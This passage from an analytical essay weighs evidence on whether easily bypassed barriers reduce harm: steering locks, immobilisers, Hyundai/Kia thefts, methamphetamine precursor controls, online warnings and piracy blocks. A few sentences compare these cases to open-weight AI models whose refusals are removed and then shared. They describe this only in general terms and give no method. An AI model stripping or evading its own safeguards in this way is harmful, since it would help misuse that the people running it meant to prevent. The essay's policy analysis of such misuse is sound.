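These studies are strong evidence for the opportunity claim, and they support the weak-barrier claim where people have little to gain from getting around the barrier. They are no evidence for the shared-bypass claim, because no driver can flatten a bump for everyone else.

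## Steering locks and engine immobilisers in cars

Car theft is a harder test of weak barriers than speeding. Car thieves mean harm, unlike most drivers who meet a speed bump, and they can learn from one theft how to carry out the next. The record is also long, because governments and manufacturers have added locks to cars since the 1960s, sometimes to every car at once and sometimes only to new ones.

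### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

A steering lock prevents anyone from steering a car without its key. Many of the early British ones were weak. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) describes a 1971 London police report in which traffic officers claimed they could defeat many of the locks when they had to move illegally parked cars. Unlike in West Germany, no central authority tested the British designs.

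The two countries also differed in coverage. West Germany required an anti-theft device on new cars and all but the slowest new motorcycles from July 1961, and on such vehicles already in use by the end of June 1962. All the manufacturers chose the steering lock. In Britain, manufacturers agreed with the Home Office to fit locks to new models from 1970 and to every new car from 1971. The agreement left out motorcycles and the millions of cars already on the road.

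In West Germany, thefts of all motor vehicles were 20 per cent lower in 1963 than in 1960, even though the number of vehicles was growing. Webb explains that the 63 per cent fall in car thefts reported in a 1976 Home Office study by Pat Mayhew and colleagues was too large, because the German police had counted motorcycles in the earlier total but not in the later one. Nobody knows how far car thefts alone fell in the first two years.

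Thefts of cars and other vehicles with at least four wheels kept falling relative to the number on the road until the end of the 1970s. Thefts of property from inside these vehicles rose sharply over the same decades, so steering locks probably did more to hold down car theft than any general decline in crime did.

Some thieves may have moved to mopeds and motorcycles, which accounted for 70 per cent of West German vehicle thefts by 1980. Many small mopeds may have been exempt from the steering-lock rule, and the locks may have worked badly on motorcycles. But thefts of two-wheelers did not outnumber car thefts until 1973, which is late if thieves switched because cars became harder to steal in 1962. Any displacement may have been largely among younger thieves, who started with mopeds because cars were already hard to steal.

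Theft of mopeds and motorcycles fell dramatically after 1980, following a law that made riders wear helmets. A thief can get round the law by bringing a helmet, but someone who steals a moped on impulse seldom has one, and a rider without one is conspicuous. By the late 1980s, yearly vehicle thefts had returned to their level of thirty years earlier, and car theft had not risen to replace moped theft. Webb's figures only compare the years before and after the law, but the size of the fall makes this one of the better examples of an easily bypassed barrier that worked.

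### When only new cars have locks

Britain's partial coverage had a very different result. Mayhew and colleagues compared samples of vehicles taken in London before and after the agreement. The table gives the numbers from *Situational measures and mechanisms*, which counts thefts together with cases of taking a car without the owner's consent.

| London sample | 1969 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| New cars taken | 192 | 47 |
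| Older cars taken | 725 | 871 |
| All cars taken | 917 | 918 |
| New cars as a share of the total | 20.9% | 5.1% |

Webb describes the figures as coming from a study sample, so the almost identical totals may reflect how many cases the researchers collected, not how many cars thieves took. The chapter takes the totals to mean that there was no change overall, which would suggest complete displacement, with thieves taking an older car for every theft the locks prevented. Nationally, however, vehicle thefts were 42 per cent higher in 1973 than in 1969.

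As a rough calculation, suppose that the mix of new and older cars among vehicles taken was the same nationally as in London. For every 100 vehicles taken in 1969, about 21 were new and 79 older. In 1973, the corresponding total was 142, of which about 7 were new and 135 older. Thefts of new cars therefore fell by about 14, while thefts of older cars rose by about 56. Even if every thief stopped by a lock took an older car instead, that would explain only about a quarter of the rise in thefts of older cars. The rest must have had some other cause, as car theft was already growing.

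The locks clearly protected the cars that had them, and thieves probably moved to older cars, whose risk of theft nearly doubled. We can't tell from these figures how many thieves moved, because the figures are consistent with either complete displacement and a rising trend in theft or partial displacement and a steeper rise.

Mayhew and colleagues expected displacement to weaken as old cars were scrapped. In 1973, only 37 per cent of London's cars had steering locks. They forecast that 81 per cent would have them by 1980, by which time casual thefts should have started to fall. The growth in recorded thefts of vehicles in England and Wales did slow. These thefts rose from 169 per 10,000 vehicles in 1980 to 204 in 1990, while thefts from vehicles rose from 154 to 319. Webb counts this as evidence that the locks were helping.

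The comparison is weak, however. Surveys found that the share of victims who told the police about a theft from a vehicle rose from 30 per cent in 1981 to 40 per cent in 1987, which alone would raise recorded thefts from vehicles by a third. More and more cars also had stereos worth stealing. And the forecast implied that thefts would fall, but they only rose more slowly. The Home Office's later review, *Reducing criminal opportunity*, makes the more modest claim that steering locks "checked" the growth in thefts, which seems about right.

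American manufacturers also fitted the locks only to new cars, starting in 1969. In a 1974 FBI survey, cars with locks made up 58 per cent of cars on the road but 45 per cent of those stolen, which implies a risk of theft about 40 per cent lower than for cars without them. Webb warns that the survey had no figures from before the locks were introduced. Older cars tend to belong to poorer people, who are more likely to park on the street in high-crime areas, so thieves might have taken older cars more often anyway.

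### Casual thieves and professionals

The effect of a lock also depends on who is trying to steal the car. Someone who wants a ride home or a joyride gains little from any particular car, but a thief who plans to sell the car or its parts gains much more and can reuse what they learn about defeating a lock in many thefts.

British police statistics recorded whether owners got their stolen cars back, but not why the cars were taken. Recovery gives some indication of motive, because cars taken for a ride usually turn up again, while cars stolen for profit often do not. Webb found that a growing proportion of stolen vehicles remained missing from the late 1970s onwards. He concluded that steering locks had reduced casual theft but were less effective against determined thieves, whose thefts increased. His reading is reasonable, though the missing cars include some whose owners arranged for them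 to disappear so they could claim the insurance. Researchers in the United States looked for the same change and found only weak evidence of it.

Stopping mainly casual thieves can still prevent a good deal of harm. The American government acted in the 1960s partly because of reports that joyriders were between 47 and 200 times more likely than other drivers to crash. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate, but it shows why the least skilled offenders were not necessarily the least dangerous. The steering lock was poorly suited to the other part of the problem, cars that were stolen and never recovered.

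### Immobilisers in the Netherlands

An electronic immobiliser stops the engine from starting unless the car recognises the key. The European Union made the device compulsory in new cars from 1998. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used this rule to estimate the device's effect on car theft in the Netherlands.

When owners choose whether to buy a security device, comparing cars with and without it is misleading, because careful owners may both buy the device and park in safer places. The European rule largely removed this problem, since whether a car had an immobiliser depended on when it was built. *The Engine Immobilizer* compared theft risk by year of manufacture, using detailed data on individual car models from 1995 to 2008.

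Displacement creates a second difficulty, because a theft that moves from a protected car to an unprotected one lowers one group's count and raises the other's. Suppose a town has 1,000 cars with immobilisers and 1,000 without, and thieves used to take 20 from each group. If ten thefts move to the unprotected group, the counts become 10 and 30. The theft rate for protected cars is now two-thirds lower than for the others, but thieves still take 40 cars in total. Van Ours and Vollaard therefore estimated both the fall in risk for cars with the device and the rise for cars without it, and combined the two.

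*The engine immobiliser* (2016) put the net reduction in car theft at 40 per cent, down from 50 per cent in the 2013 version. Manufacturers had to fit immobilisers to 34 cars, at 50 euros each, to prevent one theft, so each prevented theft cost about 1,700 euros. The 2013 version had put the cost at about 1,500 euros, which it described as a fraction of the benefit to society.

The revision shows that the estimate depends on the researchers' method. If manufacturers also improved door locks or alarms at around the time they added immobilisers, some of the 40 per cent is due to those improvements, and no adjustment for displacement can correct for that. Even so, this is the best evidence in the history of car security that a barrier fitted only to new cars can reduce theft overall. The Dutch data probably show a reduction partly because they cover a decade after the rule, during which many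 of the older cars must have left the road. The British figures for 1973 came from the first few years of the steering lock, when thieves could still choose from a large stock of cars without one.

### How thieves adapt

Professional thieves have since learned electronic ways to steal cars that have immobilisers. The Dutch figures stop in 2008, so the 40 per cent estimate is an average for the device's early years and may be too high for cars on the road now.

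It is harder to tell whether thieves also adapted to steering locks. The editor of a later reprint of Webb's study says the locks succeeded for nearly forty years in Germany and nearly thirty in Britain and the United States. Webb's American figures do not fit this well. The rate of car theft fell through the 1970s until 1983 and then rose rapidly, although by then almost every car must have had a lock. Thieves may have got better at defeating the locks, or other causes of theft may have grown. Either way, an evaluation that ended in 1983 would have made the locks look more effective than one that ended in 1990.

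### Counting cases of displacement

Defenders of situational measures often answer worries about displacement by citing a 2009 review by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers. Guerette and Bowers counted how often evaluations of many such measures found displacement or diffusion of benefits. Displacement appeared in a minority of the comparisons, about as often as diffusion did. Where crime moved to another place, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

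That is a good reason not to assume that displacement cancels the benefit of a barrier. But such a count does not measure how much crime moved. Britain's steering locks would count as one finding of displacement whether a tenth of the prevented thefts moved to older cars or all of them did. The count also leaves out displacement that the evaluations missed, and a study of car theft in the 1960s might easily have missed a shift to moped theft that took ten years.

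Reviews of crime prevention measures do not cover a random sample of barriers, so a finding about cameras, street lighting or locks in particular places may not apply to a barrier whose weakness somebody can publicise to the whole country.

### Hyundai and Kia

In the United States, Hyundai and Kia were slower than other manufacturers to fit immobilisers to their cars. Immobilisers were standard on 26 per cent of the two companies' 2015 model lines and 96 per cent of other manufacturers', according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies insurance data.

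Despite this, owners of Hyundais and Kias made theft claims at about the national average rate until 2020. Claims began to rise in mid-2020 and then climbed steeply, which HLDI attributes partly to social media videos showing how to steal the cars. The table gives claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, where one vehicle year is one car insured for a year. The claims include thefts of parts and contents as well as whole cars. All rows are for model years 2011 to 2022, and the eligible cars are those that could receive the software fix the companies introduced in February 2023.

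| Theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years | Hyundai | Kia |
|---|---|---|
| All models, before 2020 | close to the national average of under 3 | close to the national average of under 3 |
| Eligible cars, at the peak in mid-2023 | over 37 | about 31 |
| Eligible cars, December 2024 | nearly 11 | about 10 |
| All models, December 2024 | about 5 | about 6 |

(The Kia peak follows from HLDI's finding that claims had fallen by 68 per cent by December 2024.)

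The theft rate for all manufacturers together stayed fairly steady, so a general rise in car theft cannot explain the surge. The cars had not changed either; they had lacked immobilisers since they were built, but for about a decade few people seem to have known how to exploit this, or even that they could. In the model described earlier, the friction *f* was high for an ordinary person only because he did not know what to do. Once someone showed viewers how, *f* fell for all of them at the same time.

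Of the cases so far, this is the closest to a shared bypass, and it suggests that a barrier may not keep working once the way round it becomes public. Claims on the most vulnerable cars rose to more than ten times the earlier rate for the two makes. HLDI attributes the increase only partly to the videos, so some of it may have had other causes. The videos also removed only one obstacle. Thieves still had to find a suitable car, break into it in person and risk arrest, which presumably kept thefts lower than they would otherwise have been.

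### Repairing cars already sold

After the software fix, a car locked with its key fob starts only if the key is in the ignition. Owners also receive a window sticker to deter thieves. HLDI compared eligible cars with and without the fix in 2023 and 2024, adjusting for the model, the state, how built-up the area was, and the driver's age, sex and marital status. Theft claims were 46 per cent less frequent for cars with the fix, and claims for theft of the whole vehicle were 52 per cent less frequent.

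Claims for vandalism were 50 per cent more frequent on repaired cars, probably because thieves damaged them in failed theft attempts. The extra damage is a cost to the owners, but it also supports the main result. If repaired cars had fewer thefts only because their owners parked in safer places, they should have had less vandalism too.

The estimated benefit has shrunk. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* summarises HLDI's first evaluation, in which repaired cars had 53 per cent fewer theft claims than unrepaired cars. The next estimate was 48 per cent and the latest is 46. Thefts of unrepaired cars were also falling, which narrowed the gap, so the software has not necessarily become less effective.

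HLDI's monthly estimates for Hyundai show that claims for cars with the same repair status fell by about 62 per cent between July 2023 and December 2024. The total fall from the peak was 71 per cent, so most of the decline affected repaired and unrepaired cars alike. HLDI suggests that the repair campaign and its publicity discouraged thieves from trying to steal either kind. That would be a striking case of diffusion of benefits, especially as the stickers could have directed thieves towards cars without them. But the craze may also have faded by itself, as social media crazes often do, and the figures cannot separate the two explanations.

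There is no sign that thieves moved to other makes in large numbers. The National Insurance Crime Bureau's *U.S. Vehicle Thefts Experience Historic Decline* (2026) counts 659,880 stolen vehicles in 2025, and Jalopnik's *These Are The Top 10 Most Stolen Cars Of 2025* puts the 2023 total at over a million. According to Automotive Addicts, Hyundais and Kias fell from 21 to 14 per cent of stolen vehicles over those two years. These figures imply that thefts of the two makes fell by more than half, from at least 210,000 to about 92,000, and that thefts of all other makes fell by at least 28 per cent. That general decline, which followed a surge in theft during the pandemic, could still hide some displacement.

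By December 2024, nearly two years after the repair became available, about 40 per cent of the eligible cars had received it. Some of the others were no longer on the road, but even among Hyundais that were still insured, the share repaired ranged from 42 to 73 per cent, depending on the state. The Hyundai Elantra was still the most stolen car in the country in 2025, although thefts of it had fallen from 48,445 in 2023 to 21,732. *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) reports a forecast that thefts of the most vulnerable models in Los Angeles will stay above normal until at least 2042. *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived lawsuits against the companies in September 2026.

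Even this slow repair depended on manufacturers still being able to change cars they had sold years before, and on owners, who decided whether to accept the change, wanting to keep thieves out. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a version whose refusals are harder to remove, but it cannot alter copies already downloaded, and a person who intends to misuse the old version has reason to keep it.

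## Controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine

Most people who use methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant, buy it rather than make it, so only their suppliers have to deal with controls on its ingredients, called precursors. If a few suppliers find a way round a control, all their customers can still get the drug without learning the method themselves. This makes methamphetamine a better test of the shared-bypass claim than bridges or steering locks.

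American governments have tried to control both bulk and retail sales of methamphetamine's ingredients. In 1995 they acted against companies that sold the ingredients in bulk, and use of the drug fell sharply for about a year. From 2004 they limited how much cold medicine a shopper could buy, because some cold medicines contain one of the ingredients. The limits closed many home laboratories but had no visible effect on use of the drug.

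### The shortage of 1995

In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied what happened after the federal government cut off major suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in mid-1995. Most of their evidence comes from California.

| Outcome | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | from 90% to 20% | close to its old level within 18 months |
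| Hospital admissions | −50% | close to their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | −35% | close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | close to their old level within 18 months |
| Use among people arrested | −55% | not given |
| Property and violent crime | no substantial fall | – |

The price recovered within four months, but the shortage probably lasted longer. If the figure is the price of a gram as sold, buyers at the worst point paid about 13.5 times as much for the same amount of the pure drug (3 × 90 ÷ 20 = 13.5). When the price returned to normal, they were still getting a weaker drug.

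The timing is fairly convincing evidence that the shortage caused the fall in harm. Hospital admissions involving marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, so people do not seem to have switched to those drugs in large numbers, though admissions involving alcohol rose slightly. Figures from Santa Cruz County (1998) show the same pattern. Methamphetamine emergencies more than tripled between 1991 and 1994 and kept rising in the first half of 1995. They fell in the second half of that year, when local health officials reported shortages in several western cities.

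It is less clear which measure was responsible, because a federal law that tightened controls on the same ingredients also took effect in 1995. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a review of 26 studies by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, counts the law and the closure of suppliers as two separate successes. But the falls it reports for the two measures in California are almost identical, at 48 and 50 per cent for hospital admissions and 51 and 50 per cent for arrests, so it has probably counted the same falls twice.

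The government could cause such a large shortage because few companies made the ingredients. Only nine factories in the world produced them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who called the intervention "quite possibly the DEA's greatest success" in disrupting the supply of a major drug. (The DEA, or Drug Enforcement Administration, is the main federal drug agency.) Dobkin and Nicosia thought it would be hard to repeat with drugs whose supply is less centralised.

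### How long other shortages lasted

Suppliers adapted, as car thieves did to immobilisers, but the time they took varied widely. After a 1989 law, the purity of methamphetamine in the United States dropped by about 17 percentage points. It began to recover after three years and had passed 80 per cent of its earlier level within five.

In 2007, Mexico closed a company that had been supplying ingredients to illegal producers. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and voluntary admissions by 48 per cent in Texas, in both cases until 2008. The number of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 35 per cent. R&D World reports that this number generally stayed below its earlier level until the study ended in December 2014, though it may have partly recovered in 2013.

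That last result would make the closure one of the most successful drug measures on record, so it needs stronger evidence than it has. Estimates of how many people use a drug usually come from surveys, and Dobkin and Nicosia, in later work with Matthew Weinberg, judged the yearly figures from the main American drug survey to be noisy. Something else could also have changed over the seven years and contributed to the effect.

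Giommoni and colleagues say that effects on methamphetamine typically last between four months and two years, though some effects in their own review lasted longer. Controls on the ingredients of heroin and cocaine often had longer-lasting effects. The researchers suggest that methamphetamine producers can change ingredients and move their operations more easily. If so, how long a barrier works depends less on the size of the first shortage than on how many alternatives suppliers have.

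### Limits on cold medicines

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited sales of cold medicines that contain the ingredient. Shops had to keep the medicines out of customers' reach, and most states made buyers show identification. A federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006. As with paracetamol in Britain, the limits applied to ordinary shoppers, most of whom meant no harm.

In 2005, the DEA told Congress that police had seized 51 per cent fewer laboratories in Oklahoma in the first year of the state's limits, and about 42 per cent fewer in Oregon in the first four months. But laboratory discoveries had started falling across the country before most states acted, so the limits did not cause all of the decline.

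Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, dealt with this by using the different dates on which states introduced their limits. Their basic model was:

outcome in state *s*, month *t* = β × limits in force + state effect + month effect + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the month effect removes any change that all states shared. β is then the extra change in states that had introduced limits. The analysis also allowed each state to have its own trend.

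The limits reduced the number of laboratories that police discovered by 36 per cent, or about five per state per month. The number of laboratories may have fallen slightly more than this, because some police forces used the shops' records of buyers to find laboratories, which made the remaining ones more likely to be discovered. The effect was clearest for small and medium-sized laboratories. Discoveries of the largest fell by 22 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The researchers estimate that domestic production capacity fell by about a quarter.

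They found no matching change among users. The price of methamphetamine had averaged $49 a gram, and their estimates of how much it changed ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. They also found no significant change in drug arrests or in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals.

Drug tests could have missed some of the benefit. A urine test usually detects methamphetamine for three to five days after someone takes it, and halving the amount shortens that period by only 9 to 12 hours. Tests therefore measure how many people use the drug reasonably well, but measure how much they use poorly. The workplace data also ended in April 2006, too soon to show much about the states that acted last. Still, the price of the drug did not rise, and it should have if the drug had become much harder to get.

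Stricter rules had a similar result. Mississippi began requiring a prescription for these medicines in 2010. Estimates of how much the law reduced laboratory seizures range from 50 to 77 per cent, but Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no evidence that it affected the price of methamphetamine. They concluded that production could move to other states and that use was unlikely to change much. Oregon's 2006 prescription rule had no detectable effect on laboratories, probably because the state's earlier limits had left so few.

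The number of methamphetamine laboratory incidents fell steeply in the mid-2000s and then began to rise again, partly because people had found ways round the limits on pseudoephedrine. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* reports these findings from a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

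### Larger producers abroad

Home laboratories were numerous but made a minority of the drug. Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico’s domestic market* reports that the DEA recorded almost 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004, a count that includes dump sites and seized equipment. The agency estimated that domestic laboratories, excluding the largest, supplied 35 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans used that year. Most of the rest probably came from Mexico. Cutting that 35 per cent by a quarter would remove roughly 9 per cent of the national supply, which established foreign producers could replace quite easily.

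Giommoni and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr that estimated how much of the lost domestic supply foreign producers replaced. The limits more than doubled the cost of making the drug in the United States. The imported share of the market then rose from about 60 per cent to between 75 and 85 per cent near the Mexican border, and from 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent in the areas farthest from it. These imports cancelled 62 to 83 per cent of the price rise that the limits would otherwise have caused. For example, a price that would have doubled without the imports would have risen by only 17 to 38 per cent. Dobkin and colleagues' estimates, none of which exceeds about 6 per cent, suggest that foreign producers replaced even more of the lost supply.

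The limits were only one reason production moved. The DEA had already noted in the mid-2000s that the largest laboratories seemed to be leaving the United States. Some of the later growth in Mexican production would therefore have happened without the limits, and they are responsible for only part of the harm that growth caused.

There is no sign of a lasting shortage today. DEA (2025) reports that the methamphetamine it profiled from seizures within the United States in 2023 had an average purity of 95.5 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent before the shortage of 1995. According to UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, worldwide seizures of the drug tripled between 2014 and 2024, while the number of laboratories that authorities dismantled fell by 94 per cent. Part of that fall occurred because countries adopted a narrower definition of a laboratory, but UNODC also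 attributes it to production becoming larger in scale and moving to countries with weaker controls.

Larger seizures could just mean that the police are working harder, so prices are a useful check. New Zealand also restricted cold medicines, and The Spinoff's *The price of meth has been plunging in NZ* (2026) reports survey findings that the price there fell by close to 50 per cent in seven years despite record seizures. This suggests that supply has grown faster than the police can intercept it.

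### Which harms count

People who call the controls a failure mostly judge them by how available the drug was afterwards. Reason's *Congress Restricted Access to Allergy Pills* cites a federal assessment that methamphetamine in the United States had reached its highest purity and lowest price since 2005, and treats this as proof that restricting supply is futile. It also counts the burden on people who buy cold medicine to treat a cold. *The War on Drugs* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says Americans got "not much" for their loss of liberty. But its evidence is Dobkin and Nicosia's study of the government's 1995 action against bulk suppliers, and that study cannot show what the later limits on shoppers achieved.

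The controls look more effective when judged by the harm avoided while supply was short. Suppose hospital admissions halved immediately in 1995 and then rose steadily back to their old level over 18 months. They would have averaged a quarter below that level, so the total avoided would equal four and a half months of normal admissions (0.25 × 18 = 4.5). This estimate may be too low, because use had been rising before 1995 and admissions might have kept rising too. People who stayed out of hospital in 1995 still benefited, even if the drug was just as easy to buy in 1997.

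On this reading, the laboratories themselves are also a harm, because they can catch fire and they produce toxic waste. Dobkin and colleagues call the 36 per cent fall in the number of laboratories a policy success, even though they found no change in drug use. That is fair to the people who would have lived next door to a laboratory, but it leaves out anyone harmed by production abroad.

The same law can be effective by one standard and ineffective by the other. Giommoni and colleagues classify 14 of 37 measures as effective, and seven of those were limits on retail sales. Several of these qualified because they reduced the number of laboratories, although the price stayed the same. Counting only measures that reduced drug use would lower the total.

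In *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, Blemings and Cunningham (2024) conclude that the controls were probably worthwhile at first. Illegal producers then adapted, while legal buyers still faced the restrictions, and this continuing burden may have offset much of the early gain. Controls can also change who supplies the drug. Small producers had dominated the Czech market, but in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, Petruželka and Barták (2020) found more involvement by organised crime and foreign groups after new controls. They found no fall in arrests or non-fatal poisonings.

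The 1995 action seems to have been a real but temporary success. It prevented a good deal of harm and put little burden on people with colds. The case for the retail limits is weaker, because the fall in home laboratories is almost the only evidence for them and ordinary shoppers bore much of the burden.

The 1995 result matters more for the shared-bypass claim. Harm stayed lower until suppliers recovered, even though users needed no skill to benefit once they had. The retail limits had no such effect because other suppliers already served the same customers and could expand.

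Suppliers also need new ingredients for every batch, so when one measure stops working, a government can try another, as Mexico did in 2007. In a recent example described in Small Wars Journal, the purity of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, fell dramatically after China acted against the trade in its ingredients. A few people may also repackage most of the models whose refusals have been removed, but they do not have to remove the refusals again for each new user.

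## Warnings and blocks on the internet

Moving a methamphetamine laboratory to another country takes money and time, but a person who can't use one website can usually open another within seconds. This makes the internet a harder test of weak barriers than bridges or cars. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) describes an online world where geography no longer limits who can deal with whom and cybercriminals regularly trade services. If offenders can relocate this easily, a barrier at any one site should achieve very little.

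In terms of the earlier model, the friction that matters is the easier of two ways round:

effective *f* = the smaller of (effort to get past the barrier) and (extra effort to use another route)

A high fence on a bridge is very hard to get past, and going elsewhere may mean crossing a city. Online, switching to another site may take almost no effort, in which case even an unbreakable block on one site would prevent almost nothing. But people still have to know of another site, trust it and find what they want there, so switching sometimes takes more effort than it seems.

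UNODC cites a study of pimps who advertised on Backpage and Craigslist, two American classified advertising sites, as evidence that offenders do not always move elsewhere. Police action relating to the sites did not displace the pimps' advertising. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the pimps kept using the same sites, the police had not stopped any advertising that could have moved.

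### A warning before a pornography site

The weakest barrier online is a message that anyone can click past. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of such messages in Australia. The researchers built a working bodybuilding website and advertised it on social media to men aged 18 to 30. The site carried a fake advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, which shows adults who may look younger. They used this type of pornography as a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material.

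Between November 2017 and April 2019, 419 people clicked on the advertisement. The site sent 100 of them straight to a landing page, where they could enter or leave. The others first saw one of four full-screen warnings:

- the material might harm viewers (74 people)
- it might harm the people shown (65)
- police could trace users (81)
- viewing it might be illegal in some countries (99)

Without a warning, 73 per cent tried to enter the pornography site. With the warning about illegality, 48 per cent did, according to CrimeSolutions, an American government register of crime prevention programmes. For the warning about tracing, the odds ratio of 2.64 implies that about 51 per cent tried to enter. In the group with the weakest result, 62 per cent did, but the groups were so small that the difference from the unwarned group could easily be chance. Even the 25-point fall with the illegality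 warning has a wide margin of error, roughly 13 percentage points either side.

Some of the effect may have come from the interruption. People who saw a warning had to click once to dismiss it and again to enter, while the unwarned group clicked only once. No group saw a blank screen or a neutral message, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the extra click.

These men had also clicked on an advertisement they happened to see on a bodybuilding site, so turning back probably mattered little to many of them. The trial recorded one decision on one site, and someone who left could have opened a different pornography site a minute later.

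*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes a second trial with a similar result. The researchers advertised a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded their own sexual images of women, and 528 men took part. Among those who saw no warning, 60 per cent tried to enter the site, compared with 43 per cent of those who read that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and 38 per cent of those who also saw an animation.

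Committed offenders seem to react differently. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, an interview study of people arrested for such offences, most participants had never seen a warning online, and those who had seen one ignored it. One recalled seeing messages about illegal images and said, "I carried on." But this study could not include anyone whom a warning had stopped. The Oxford interviews with people who had taken paracetamol overdoses had the same limitation.

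Warnings may also work better when readers have their own reason to heed them. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* describes a randomised trial on a real communication platform. Warnings about sexual predation reduced risky behaviour among high-risk female users but had no effect on men. In one part of the platform, the effect on women lasted 12 weeks.

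Like these warnings, a model's refusal may remove an excuse, and unlike them, it also withholds the answer. But the two most effective warnings in the first trial raised the prospect of police attention, which a refusal from a model running on someone's own computer does not.

### The reThink chatbot on Pornhub

Since early 2021, the pornography site Pornhub has shown a warning to people in the United Kingdom whose search terms suggest they are looking for child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added reThink, a scripted chatbot that directs them to Stop It Now, a free and anonymous support service. Some users complained to the chatbot that they were not getting the results they had searched for, so the site seems to have withheld results as well as warning people, which makes this barrier more like a refusal than the Australian ones.

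*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) tracked the share of all Pornhub searches in the country that triggered the warning. The clearest comparison is between the same month in three different years.

| July | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| 2023 | Reworded warning, with the chatbot switched off for most of the month | 0.088% |

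The share of such searches was a fifth lower with the chatbot in place, and 9 per cent higher when it was off. Comparing periods with the chatbot on, off and on again gives better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, as with the removal and return of the barriers on Auckland's Grafton Bridge. But Pornhub had changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before July 2023, so the chatbot was not the only difference. When the chatbot came back in August, the share did not differ significantly from its level before the chatbot existed, although that last period was only a few weeks long.

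The larger gap is that Scanlan and colleagues have no data from before the first warning. They had planned to include those months, but their data begin in July 2021, about five months after the warning started. They can therefore compare a warning and a chatbot with a warning alone, but cannot estimate the warning's own effect. They conclude that the two together reduced these searches. This is plausible, since searches fell over the two years, but the fall could have had other causes.

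They also report that 82 per cent of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one, and they call these a "desist" group. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of these people would have made only one such search anyway. Each session also records only one browser's history on one device, so a user who came back on a phone or in a private window would appear as someone new.

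Many people who started with a search of this kind stayed on the site and watched other videos, which the researchers describe as legal alternatives. If they did this instead of looking for abuse material elsewhere, the barrier reduced harm. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that these people may also have concluded that Pornhub did not have what they wanted and gone to another site.

Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and received 1,656 requests for more information, or about one for every 1,700 appearances. The researchers traced 68 calls and chats to the scheme. The scheme's effect also faded, most noticeably after the first three months, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message and learned to ignore it.

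### Blocking one piracy site or many

Blocks on piracy sites allow a more direct test of whether people move elsewhere, because researchers have followed the same users across many sites. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) covers three rounds of blocking that British courts ordered. In May 2012 the main internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They blocked 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

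All the pirated films stayed online. People could visit an unblocked site, find a copy of a blocked site at a new address, or use a virtual private network (VPN), a service that makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

Because the blocks covered almost the whole country at once, Danaher and colleagues had no unaffected region to use as a comparison. They compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. In simplified form, their model was:

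log(visits) = user effect + β₁ × after + β₂ × (after × earlier visits to blocked sites) + error

The term *after* is 0 before the block and 1 afterwards, so β₁ measures changes that affected everyone. β₂ is the additional change for each monthly visit a person used to make to the blocked sites. For paid legal streaming in 2014, β₂ was 0.0104, so each of those monthly visits was associated with about 1 per cent more legal use after the block.

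| Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid legal streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, in 2012 | −80% to −95% | Rose for torrent sites | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19, in 2013 | −80% to −90% | Fell for file-storage sites, but not for torrent sites | Rose | +8% |
| 53, in 2014 | −88% | Fell | No clear change | +7% to +12% |

Blocking one site mainly moved people to others, while blocking many sites led some people to use legal services. The gain was small in absolute terms, at 0.16 to 0.25 extra visits a month per affected user in 2014, or about one every four to six months. The 2013 increase is less certain because the researchers had data for only ten groups of users, and on a stricter test it was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

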